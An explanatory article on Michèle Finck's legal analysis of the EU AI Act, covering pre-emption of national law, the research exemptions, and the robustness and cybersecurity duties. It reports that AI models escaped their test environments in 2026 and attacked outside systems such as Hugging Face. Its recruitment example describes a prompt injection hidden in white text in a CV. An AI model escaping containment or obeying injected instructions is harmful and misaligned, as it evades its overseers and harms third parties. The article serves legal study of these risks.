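# Michèle Finck on the design of the EU AI Act

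## Who is Michèle Finck, and what law is she assessing?

Michèle Finck is a legal scholar from Luxembourg who works on European Union law and digital technology. She has held the chair of law and artificial intelligence at the University of Tübingen in Germany since July 2021. Since 2022 she has published on the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which the EU adopted in 2024. The Act sets rules for companies that develop AI systems and organisations that use them, with stricter rules for greater risks to people. Finck writes about the Act's design: which systems and activities it covers, how much room it leaves to national parliaments, whether engineers can apply its technical requirements, and whether people can get a usable explanation when an AI system contributes to a decision about them. In 2026 she published a commentary on the whole Act and joined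 a panel of experts that advises the authorities enforcing it.

### Career and earlier research

Finck studied law at King's College London, the Sorbonne and the European University Institute in Florence, according to the profile *Michèle Finck* by CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation. She completed a doctorate in European law at Oxford in 2015 and moved to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich in 2017. The institute's *Michèle Finck Appointed Professor of Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes her as the first holder of the Tübingen chair. The Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, a private foundation, funds the chair with a budget of just under €3 million from July 2021 to September 2031, according to its *Endowed professorship for the law of artificial intelligence*.

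Her first book, *Subnational Authorities in EU Law* (2017), was about regional and local government. Its underlying question, which level of government may legislate on what, comes up again in her later argument that the AI Act displaces national law. By 2018 she was writing mainly about digital platforms, blockchains and data protection.

The best-known piece from that period is Finck (2019), a study for the European Parliament on whether blockchains can comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep in parallel and that is hard to alter afterwards. The European Parliament's summary, *Blockchain and the General Data Protection Regulation* (2019), identifies two assumptions in the GDPR that are hard to reconcile with blockchains. The first is that at least one controller is responsible for each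 item of personal data, but a blockchain spreads responsibility over many participants. The second is that data can be corrected or erased when the law requires it, but blockchain designers deliberately make changes difficult so that users can trust the record. Finck found a significant tension between blockchains and the GDPR but declined to give a general verdict on compliance. The European Parliament briefing on her study explains that each blockchain has to be assessed case by case.

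She took a similar approach to the EU's Data Governance Act, which regulates companies that broker data sharing. In a 2023 article, Finck and Gabriele Carovano called the law's efforts laudable but found several of its assumptions questionable and identified requirements that some brokers could not meet. Their abstract is on the page of the University of Tübingen's *Chair for Law and Artificial Intelligence*. Finck's later articles on the AI Act follow much the same pattern, in that she approves of the aim but doubts whether the provisions can achieve it.

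Finck also writes with computer scientists. In 2020 she and four co-authors from that field tried to turn data minimisation into something an engineer could apply to a personalisation system. Data minimisation is the GDPR rule that an organisation should process no more personal data than its purpose needs. In 2022 she published on explanations of machine-learning models with Sebastian Bordt, Eric Raidl and Ulrike von Luxburg, a machine-learning researcher at Tübingen. The University of Tübingen's research portal lists a project by Finck, von Luxburg and Stefan Thomas that runs from 2024 to 2031. Finck co-directs an institute for AI and law whose members, according to the university, come from both disciplines. She also sits on the steering committee of the university's machine-learning cluster. Her university biography, *Michèle Finck*, lists policy work, including membership of the Council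 of Europe's ad hoc committee on AI and advice to the European Commission and the European Parliament.

### How the AI Act came about

The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems largely by their makers' intended use, which left no obvious place for a model that people can use for almost anything. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), ChatGPT's rapid spread surprised European policymakers, and they responded with a parallel track of rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own products.

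Negotiators for the Commission, the Parliament and the member states reached political agreement on 8 December 2023 (*Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification*, 2024). Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions (Wedel, *Rechtliche Rahmenbedingungen für KI in der EU*, 2024). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave its formal consent on 21 May. That day, the industry association KI Bundesverband welcomed the clarity for its members but listed open questions, including the structure of national supervision (*Annahme des AI Acts durch den Rat der Europäischen Union*, 2024). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

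The Act's duties did not all apply when it entered into force. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since the summer of 2025, as the Science Media Center notes in *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

### Four tiers and a separate track for models

The top tier consists of practices the Act prohibits outright. Article 5, as adopted in 2024, lists eight, including manipulative techniques that cause people significant harm, social scoring, inferring emotions at work or in schools, and, with exceptions, police use of real-time biometric identification in public places.

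High-risk systems come next, and most of the Act concerns them. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in the Act's third annex, which covers areas such as recruitment, education, credit scoring, law enforcement and migration. High-risk systems may enter the market only if they meet a set of requirements.

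A third group has transparency duties. People who chat with a machine must be able to learn that it is one, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. Everything else, such as a spam filter, falls into the lowest tier, which *Face Recognition* (2024) describes as free of further obligations.

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from these risk levels. Their providers (the companies that develop them and put them on the market) must document the model, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy on copyright. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI Act der Europäischen Union* (2024) explains that the duties increase with computing power. If training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, the law presumes that the model is capable enough to create systemic risk, meaning risk on the scale of the whole Union. Its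 provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

### A law on the model of product safety

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an early analysis of the proposal, traced its system of conformity assessment for high-risk AI to existing EU product-safety law, which covers products such as toys, machines and lifts. Under this system, the legislature sets general requirements, the manufacturer shows before sale that the product meets them, and public authorities check products once they are on the market.

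Under the AI Act, for example, a company that wants to sell credit-scoring software to banks must run a risk management system, control the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, design the software to keep logs and allow human oversight, give the banks instructions, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act states these requirements in general terms. The detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement.

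The company then carries out a conformity assessment. For credit scoring and most other uses listed in the third annex, it does this itself. For certain biometric systems and many regulated products, an independent testing organisation, which the law calls a notified body, must be involved. The company then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark (also found on toys and toasters) and enters the system in an EU database. Once banks use the software, the company must monitor its performance and report serious incidents. A market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products after sale, can demand documents, order corrections or have the system taken off the market. The bank also has duties as a deployer, the Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority.

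Under this arrangement, the provider carries most of the burden, and most of the checking happens before sale. The person who applies for the loan appears late in the process, and a scoring system can meet its technical standard and still treat that person unfairly. Finck's chair raised the same concern in the announcement of a workshop in July 2025. The University of Tübingen wrote there that legal scholars had stressed the Act's resemblance to a product-safety regime and its comparatively weaker focus on fundamental rights. It credited these observations to other scholars, not to Finck.

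### Finck's writings on the Act

The publication list of the University of Tübingen and the chair's news pages contain seven works by Finck that deal with the Act directly or in substantial part:

- 2022, with Melanie Fink: *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, on whether EU bodies can still give proper reasons for their decisions when they rely on AI, and whether the draft Act would help.
- 2022, with Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg: *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, on why a common technical method for explaining models does not serve the aims of legal duties to explain.
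- 2024, with the psychologist Christian Montag: *Successful implementation of the EU AI Act requires interdisciplinary efforts*, a short piece on putting the Act into practice.
- 2025, with Henrik Nolte and Miriam Rateike: *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, on legal problems in the provisions on these two properties, for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models.
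- 2025: *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption*, on the clauses that are meant to keep scientific research outside the Act.
- 2026: *The Constitutional Dimension of AI Regulation in the EU*, on what the Act does to the member states' power to legislate.
- 2026: *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act: A Commentary*, on every article of the Act.

Most of this work came after the Act was adopted. Only the two 2022 papers appeared early enough for legislators to use, and Bordt, Finck and their co-authors addressed the negotiations then under way. The later texts take the Act's wording as given, so their practical advice is mainly for the people who interpret and apply it. In the article on research, for instance, Finck calls for clearer interpretive guidance.

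Finck's commentary, *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Finck, 2026), is by far the largest of the seven, at 776 pages. A legal commentary goes through a statute provision by provision, explaining what each one means and where the meaning is doubtful. Lawyers and judges use such books for reference, so a reading that Finck proposes there may reach people who don't read law journals. An introduction covers the Act's history, regulatory theory and the legal status of recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law). Thirteen chapters then follow the thirteen chapters of the Act, and the one on high-risk systems alone has more than 880 numbered paragraphs. Oxford University Press had planned the book for 2025 and published it in February 2026. According to the publisher, it also covers implementing acts and "emerging soft law", meaning non-binding guidance.

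Finck sounds more favourable towards regulation in general than her critical articles might suggest. In ZEISS's undated *Interview with Professor Michèle Finck*, she compares AI with chemicals and food, which the law allows onto the market only after somebody has sufficiently managed their risks. She presents this product-safety logic without reservation. She also credits the Act with foresight because its rules for models with systemic risk aim to prevent harm. "Good regulation should both protect society and encourage innovation", she says, and she mentions the Act's instruments for regulatory experiments as an example of the second aim. The setting was friendly, since ZEISS belongs to the foundation that funds her chair and the interviewer did not ask about defects in the Act. Still, her answers fit her academic work, in which she objects to particular provisions but not to the decision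 to regulate AI.

### From commentator to adviser

On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed Finck to the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts that Article 68 of the Act provides for, and announced the Panel the same day in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). On 2 July her university, the University of Tübingen, described the appointment in *Michèle Finck and the CZS Institute for AI and Law* (2026) as "a shift from studying these rules to helping put them into practice".

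The Panel advises national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. It helps develop methods for evaluating these models and advises on which of them present systemic risk. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains the Panel's strongest instrument, the qualified alert. The experts can warn the AI Office by simple majority if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission may then demand documents from the provider, evaluate the model, request measures or place the model in the stricter systemic-risk category. If a third of its members agree, the Panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider, though the AI Office may refuse.

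Panel members serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms. They must publish a declaration of interests, have no conflict of interest with AI providers, take no instructions from anyone, and keep what they learn on the Panel confidential. The European Commission lists Finck under Luxembourg, among colleagues who mostly come from technical fields. It also reports that the Panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models.

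Finck thus advises the enforcers of a law whose drafting she has criticised in print. Before joining the Panel, she wrote the sections of her commentary on Article 68 and the alert procedure. All seven works listed above were public, at least as preprints, before her appointment. Her two roles overlap only partly, since the Panel deals chiefly with general-purpose models, while her articles devote far more space to high-risk systems, public administration, research and the powers of the member states.

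## What does the Act cover, and what does it leave unregulated?

The AI Act covers nearly every AI system that organisations sell or use professionally in the EU, but most of these systems belong to the lowest tier and carry almost no duties. Finck's main constitutional argument is that member states largely cannot fill this gap with their own rules, so the Act's biggest effect is probably on national parliaments. The Act does not apply at all to some activities, such as scientific research and military use. Finck has written separately about how hard it is to tell where the research exemption ends.

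### The pre-emption thesis

The argument appears in *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, an article for the 2026 volume of the Common Market Law Review. The journal's advance listing gives no author, but the University of Tübingen lists an article by Finck on the Act's "Impact on Member State Competence" as forthcoming in the same journal and year. The subject is the same, so this is almost certainly the same article under a new title.

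Finck argues that the AI Act deregulates far more than it regulates. She calls it a "constitutional oddity" because it takes up almost the whole policy space of AI systems but places substantive obligations on only a fraction of them. She uses the term legal imagination for the story people tell about what a law is and does, and the usual story about the Act concerns its detailed requirements.

Under the EU treaties, both the EU and the member states may legislate on the internal market, but a member state may do so only as far as the EU has not. Lawyers call the resulting loss of national power pre-emption, and its extent depends on the kind of EU law. Under minimum harmonisation, national rules must meet the EU standard but may be stricter. Maximum harmonisation, which Finck sees in the AI Act, also bars stricter national rules.

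Finck adds that "this is not a critique of harmonization", and a supporter of a single European market for AI could accept her whole description. She objects to a debate that looks only at the Act's requirements and misses what she considers its real purpose, which is to stop divergent national rules from splitting the market. She wants people to discuss the Act as a market-integration measure as well as a regulatory framework.

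The text that the EU adopted in 2024 supports much of it. Article 1 lists a better internal market among the Act's purposes and provides for harmonised rules on placing AI systems on the market (making them available in the EU for the first time), putting them into service (supplying them for first use) and using them. It does not limit these rules to risky systems. Recital 1 goes further, stating in its last sentence that the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". If courts read this literally, a national parliament needs express permission in the Act before it legislates on AI.

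The Act explicitly lets member states pass stricter laws in only a few areas. Article 2(11) lets them keep or adopt laws that better protect workers when employers use AI. Article 5(5) allows stricter laws on real-time remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition by police in public places. Article 26(10) does the same for later identification, such as when police search recorded video for a suspect's face. None of these provisions covers a national law on pricing software or film recommendations.

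### An example: software that sets rents

Suppose a company sells software that learns from local listings and recommends rents to housing companies. The software is an AI system under the Act because it infers its recommendations from data. None of the prohibitions apply, rent setting is not on the list of high-risk uses, and the software does not interact with tenants or generate deepfakes. It therefore falls into the lowest tier. Under Article 4 of the 2024 text, the developer and the housing companies must make sure their staff know enough about AI. Beyond that, Article 95 only encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

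Suppose a national parliament blames such software for rising rents and requires an independent test before the software can be sold. This law would very likely fail because it adds a condition for placing an AI system on the market, and the EU legislature chose to impose such conditions only on high-risk systems. A ban on using the software would meet the same objection, since Article 1 also covers use.

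The parliament would do better to cap the rent for every flat, however the landlord set it. A rent cap does not single out AI, and the Act does not regulate rents. It is harder to predict whether the Act would allow a duty on landlords to tell tenants that software proposed the rent. Article 50(6) leaves room for national transparency duties on deployers, but Article 50 covers chatbots, deepfakes and similar systems, so paragraph 6 may not extend to other software.

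Under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a state that wants stricter rules after harmonisation can ask the Commission to approve a new national measure. The state needs new scientific evidence, the problem must be specific to that state, and the measure must protect the environment or the working environment, so a measure against high rents would not qualify.

### How much room do member states keep?

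In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius listed among their significant concerns the risk that maximum harmonisation would pre-empt legitimate national AI policy, and they urged the legislature to address it. The legislature later added the exception for workers and the permission for stricter biometric laws, but it kept the sentence in recital 1. Finck makes the same basic legal point, but she treats pre-emption as the Act's main effect rather than one danger among several, and she declines to call it a flaw.

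A lawyer defending a national ban on rent-setting software would have a respectable case. Under Protocol 25 to the EU treaties, when the EU legislates in an area of shared power, member states lose power only over the elements that the EU law governs. On this view, the Act does not govern a tier on which it imposes no duties, so states remain free to regulate it. Recital 1 is less of an obstacle than it looks, because recitals help courts interpret the articles of an EU law but are not binding, and no article of the Act contains a general ban on national restrictions. Recital 63 also points towards more national freedom. It states that classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under national law, which presupposes that national law can still forbid some uses.

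This reading works well for general laws that happen to affect AI, such as tenancy law or criminal law. It is much weaker for laws aimed at AI systems in the lowest tier. The EU legislature considered those systems and chose voluntary codes for them in Article 95. A state that makes the same requirements compulsory contradicts that choice. The exceptions for workers and biometric identification would also have little purpose if states could add stricter rules anyway.

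Italy's Law 132 of 2025 allows lawyers and other professionals to use AI only for supporting tasks and requires them to tell their clients about it. Much of the software they use, such as a drafting assistant in a law firm, is not high-risk. If the pre-emption thesis is right, the limit on use may be pre-empted, but the duty to inform clients is more likely to survive because of Article 50(6).

Member states do keep control over how supervision is organised, which affects who enforces the rules but not what the rules require. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Act*, national authorities designate and monitor the bodies that test AI systems, and they carry out market surveillance. In Germany, according to IEP Berlin's *The AI Act in Germany* (2026), the implementing law provides for a separate body to oversee sensitive high-risk systems, including those in policing, border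 control and the courts. However, the Länder (the federal states) supervise AI that their own authorities develop or use, because of doubts about whether the constitution allows federal oversight of state authorities.

The Act may also affect national law by triggering the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, according to a 2025 post on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law forum. The Charter binds member states only when they act within the scope of EU law, and the Act brings more of their administrative decisions within that scope. National administrative law could become more European as a result, giving people who deal with public offices a source of protection that a simple comparison of regulation with deregulation would miss.

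It is harder to show that displacement of national law is the Act's primary effect than to show that it happens, because that depends on which laws member states would otherwise have passed, and nobody can observe that. If few parliaments ever wanted to regulate spam filters, their loss of the power to do so is mostly theoretical. The thesis matters more when the EU weakens or delays the Act's requirements, as in the Commission's 2025 proposal to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. During such a delay, companies do not yet have to follow the EU's rules, and member states may still be unable to impose their own.

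### The two research exemptions

The Act covers even systems in the lowest tier, which is why member states have trouble regulating them. The legislature wanted to keep scientific research outside the Act, but Finck thinks the exemptions may not provide the safe space it envisioned. According to the University of Tübingen's summary of her 2025 editorial, *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption*, she argues that the exemptions are ambiguous and difficult to apply, so researchers cannot be sure when the Act covers their work.

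The difficulty starts with the Act's two research exemptions, which have different limits. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. This exemption attaches to the system or model itself, so it continues to apply while researchers use it. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity, but only before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. It has no "sole purpose" condition, so a company building a commercial product can rely on it, but it does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

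The Act does not define scientific research, which makes the "sole purpose" exemption hard to apply. It seems to cover a computer scientist who trains a model only to study how it learns. A psychologist who buys commercial emotion-recognition software for an experiment is not exempt, because the manufacturer developed the software for sale and recital 25 keeps such tools under the Act. Many machine-learning researchers also publish their models online for anyone to download. Their own purpose may be purely scientific, but they cannot control how others use the models. A separate exemption for open-source systems helps some of these researchers, but it does not apply to high-risk systems.

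Projects with commercial partners are harder still. Suppose a university and a recruitment firm jointly develop software that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use. The university wants to publish on bias in hiring and the firm wants a product, so the project has two purposes and Article 2(6) probably does not apply at all. Article 2(8) protects the partners while they train and test the software on old applications. Once they try it on people applying for real jobs, they are testing in real-world conditions, and Article 60 requires, among other things, a test plan approved by the market surveillance authority and the applicants' informed consent. If the university later uses the software to fill its own posts, it has put a high-risk system into service and may have all the duties of a provider.

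Article 2(8)'s exemption for research arguably adds nothing to the Act. Most of the Act's duties arise only when somebody places a system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, so research before that point would be free of them even without an exemption. On this view, the exemption only reassures researchers, except where a duty applies to the development phase. For example, Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use.

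In its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission accepts that developers may experiment before launch with manipulative techniques that the Act would forbid in a consumer product. Finck called for clearer guidance later that year, so she evidently did not consider the matter settled. Wernick and Meding (2025) share her concern in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*. They argue that the Act's duties could apply to AI researchers in many more cases than expected, and that its documentation and compliance requirements could hinder science. Both work at the Tübingen institute that Finck co-directs, so their agreement with her is not independent confirmation.

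### The exemption in the 2026 inquiries

Finck's editorial is about researchers who may fall under the Act without expecting it. In 2026, lawyers began to argue that the research exemption prevents the Commission from acting against two of the largest AI companies.

In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Office, which has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August, sent both companies requests for information. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Office had judged the documents the companies provided voluntarily to be insufficient.

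*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. On the record, its spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the legal dispute public, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reproduces the main statements. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting the agent into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would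 not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

The official's test has little basis in the wording of the Act. The rules for models apply to a company when it places a model on the market, not when its model affects the market. The clause on real-world testing also gives the official little support. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data, and an accident does not fit that definition well.

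Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission's position that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". If a company sells a model, the Commission can ask whether the company managed the risks properly during development. Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, under which the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

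This argument is weakest for a model that never goes on sale, and the Hugging Face case may involve one. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that OpenAI's technical report found that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident, and argues that models never released publicly may still fall under the Act. Recital 97 supports both sides. It states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but it excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping. The binding definition in Article 3(63) repeats the research exception and omits "always", so Scannell's side has the stronger text on this point. If a model was already on the EU market at the time of the test, Article 2(8) does not protect its provider, because it covers only activity before a model is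 placed on the market. Each model's release history could therefore decide much of the case.

Other lawyers are less certain than Scannell. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that experts have not agreed on what the AI Office may do about a model that its developer is still testing. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported. The Commission seems to take a broad view of the reporting duty. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, in which models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a repository of software packages.

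Finck does not appear to have taken a public position on the inquiries. She belongs to the Scientific Panel, which Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen addressed on 9 October. Bot Mutiny reports that experts on the Panel warned of inadequate security and safety practices at leading labs, but nothing links that warning to Finck personally.

If testing before release lies outside the Act, the Act arguably leaves that field open to member states, and a national parliament could pass its own law on how labs must contain their models. The word "development" in recital 1 is an argument against this reading. If that argument failed, a parliament could regulate the testing of the world's most powerful models but still could not require a test of rent-setting software.

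## Are the Act's robustness and cybersecurity rules clear enough to apply?

If member states can add little to the Act, a lot depends on whether the EU's requirements work. The rules on robustness and cybersecurity only partly work. A company that sells recruitment software can learn from the Act which kinds of failure it must guard against, but not how much protection is enough or how to measure it. The legislature left both points to technical standards, which are so late that the EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

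Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) examine these rules term by term in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. They interpret the legal text and compare it with machine learning research, but acknowledge that they have no empirical data on how hard the rules are to implement.

### What Articles 15 and 55 require

Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in all three throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*).

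Paragraph 4 deals with robustness. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies inside them or in their surroundings, and providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the input for later decisions.

Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change how they are used, what they produce or how well they perform. It lists several kinds of attack, such as planting false examples in the training data (data poisoning) and designing inputs that make the model err (adversarial examples), and ends the list with "model flaws".

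Article 55 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test the models by attacking them and to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. The article does not mention robustness.

### Matching the law to machine learning

Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as using "robustness" for unintentional problems and "cybersecurity" for deliberate ones. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both. A model has non-adversarial robustness if it keeps performing well when its data are noisy or differ from the training data, for example because a hospital has bought a new X-ray machine. It has adversarial robustness if it withstands inputs that somebody has altered to mislead it, sometimes by changing a few pixels. An engineer can therefore look to research on non-adversarial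 robustness for paragraph 4 and to much of the research on adversarial robustness for paragraph 5.

The paper offers this division as a simple model, not a full definition, because cybersecurity also includes problems such as model theft. The division also conflicts with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which covers accidental threats as well as deliberate ones. This matters in practice because Article 42(2) of the AI Act treats a certificate under the 2019 law as evidence that a system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

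Part of the confusion comes from the drafting history. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI counted resistance to attacks as part of "technical robustness". The Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its 2021 proposal, but Recital 27 of the final Act still follows the 2019 classification.

### An example: software that ranks applicants

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The software uses another provider's large language model and has learned from past CVs and hiring decisions. Different failures fall under different provisions:

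| Failure | Provision | Level of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots, and the rankings become less accurate | Article 15(4), robustness | As resilient as possible |
| The software retrains on hiring decisions that its own rankings influenced | Article 15(4), feedback loops | Eliminate or reduce the risk as far as possible |
| An applicant hides an instruction to the model in white text on a white page | Article 15(5), adversarial examples | Resilient, with solutions appropriate to the circumstances and risks |
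| Somebody plants fake CVs in the training data | Article 15(5), data poisoning | The same |
| A thief copies the language model from its provider's servers | Article 55(1)(d), if the model has systemic risk | Adequate |

Other cases are harder to classify. Applicants may follow a career coach's advice and repeat phrases that the software scores highly. They mean to influence the ranking, but they may be telling the truth, and the company sees only that its rankings have got worse.

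It is also debatable whether an applicant is an "unauthorised" third party, since the employer invited the CV. The better reading is that an applicant is authorised to submit a CV but not to manipulate the result. Paragraph 5 expressly covers misleading inputs, and it would achieve little if it excluded everyone who is allowed to submit inputs.

### How much protection is enough?

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while Article 15(4) requires systems to be as resilient as possible. Nolte and colleagues resolve the conflict by reading paragraph 4 as a specific form of the general principle in paragraph 1, so that "appropriate" robustness means as resilient as possible. Paragraph 5 requires only that systems be "resilient" against attacks, from which they infer a slightly lower standard for cybersecurity. They suggest this is because providers have more control over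 their own errors than over attackers' behaviour.

This fits the Act's wording, but it may make little practical difference. The authors add that Article 8 requires providers to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, and that Article 9 lets them balance the requirements against each other and accept some remaining risk. Because both articles apply to robustness and cybersecurity alike, providers will probably apply much the same standard to each.

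Measuring robustness is also a problem. Engineers often compare a model's accuracy on ordinary data with its accuracy on altered data, but the Act does not define accuracy and lets the provider choose the metric. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants are suitable. On older CVs, the software finds 80 of them and wrongly selects 20 others, so it classifies 96% of all applicants correctly. On CVs written with chatbots, it finds only 50 and again wrongly selects 20, so it classifies 93% correctly. The software looks robust because its accuracy has fallen by only three percentage points, but the share of suitable applicants it finds has fallen from 80% to 50%.

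Nolte and colleagues warn of such "robustness hacking" and want standards and Commission guidelines to explain how providers should choose a metric. They also point to research in which making a model more robust reduced its accuracy, though other researchers dispute that the two goals conflict. They do not expect standards to prescribe a particular balance, so providers would have to find one, justify it and document it.

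The meaning of "consistent" performance is similarly unclear. The authors suggest that low variance, meaning small fluctuations in a metric over time, could count as consistent, but the acceptable amount depends on the context. The Act also leaves "lifecycle" undefined and elsewhere uses "lifetime". If "lifecycle" includes development, it is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), which exempts development work before release. The authors think the legislature may have wanted providers to consider Article 15 during design and not only once the system is ready. They ask standards bodies to define both words.

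### A secure model in an insecure system

Article 15 regulates whole systems, while machine-learning researchers mostly test models. Besides the model, a system contains databases, user interfaces and software that prepares the input. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess each component individually and then combine the results, because paragraph 5 lists training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model as separate targets of attack.

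Testing each component separately could miss failures that arise between components. In the white-text attack, the program that reads the CV correctly extracts all the text, and the language model follows an instruction, as its makers trained it to do. Each part might pass its own test, yet the applicant gets an undeserved ranking. The authors mention dependencies between technical solutions as a difficulty, but a usable standard would also have to require testing the complete system by attacking it.

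Paragraph 5 also distinguishes "AI specific vulnerabilities" from system vulnerabilities in general and defines neither. The paper proposes a test, which is to imagine that the provider replaces the AI model with fixed rules written by people. If the weakness disappears, it is specific to AI. The test works for an instruction hidden in a CV, which a simple keyword filter would ignore. It works less well when an applicant hides fifty keywords copied from the job advertisement in the CV, because the keywords would fool the filter too. Under the test, this weakness is not specific to AI, although the CV is plainly an input designed to cause a mistake. The company would still have to resist the attack under paragraph 5's general rule.

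They find three further gaps in paragraphs 4 and 5:

- "Model flaws" has no established meaning in machine learning. The authors read it as flaws that let somebody exploit an AI-specific vulnerability, and want standards to define it.
- Paragraph 4 demands organisational measures, such as rules for staff, but paragraph 5 mentions only technical ones. The gap matters less because Article 26 requires deployers to take both kinds when they follow the provider's instructions. The authors still ask for clarification.
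- The rule on feedback loops covers only systems that go on learning. A fixed model can also change its own future input, for example if applicants discover what it rewards and rewrite their CVs. Providers may still have to deal with this under paragraph 1, because it affects accuracy.

### What Article 55 leaves out

Article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity, while Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level. In English, "adequate" can suggest a lower standard. A possible reason for one, according to Nolte and colleagues, is that a general-purpose model has so many uses that its provider cannot foresee every attack. But they also give evidence that the two words mean the same thing. The French, Spanish, German and Italian versions each use a single word in both articles, and recital 115 uses both English terms in one sentence about the same measures. Nolte and colleagues leave the question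 to standards bodies, but the language versions are strong evidence for a single level because all of them are equally authentic.

A bigger difference is that Article 55 leaves out robustness. The authors found no explicit duty to make general-purpose models resilient to noisy or changing data, even when the models present systemic risk. The Act doesn't explain why, and the authors suspect that the difficult political negotiations over these models contributed. Providers must assess systemic risks, and recital 110 lists a model's reliability among the factors that influence those risks. The assessment could therefore cover some accidental failures, but only those with very large effects.

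The recruitment company must therefore make its product robust even though it cannot retrain the language model inside it. Article 25(4) helps somewhat by requiring the company and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the company needs.

### What standards can settle

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that follows a harmonised standard gets the presumption of compliance only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

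Nolte and colleagues want standards and Commission guidelines to turn vague terms into technical requirements, set the required levels of robustness, cybersecurity and consistency, and explain how to evaluate systems and their components. They also hope that the benchmarks the Commission must encourage under Article 15(2) will help, though that paragraph mentions accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity. They propose no metrics or thresholds of their own.

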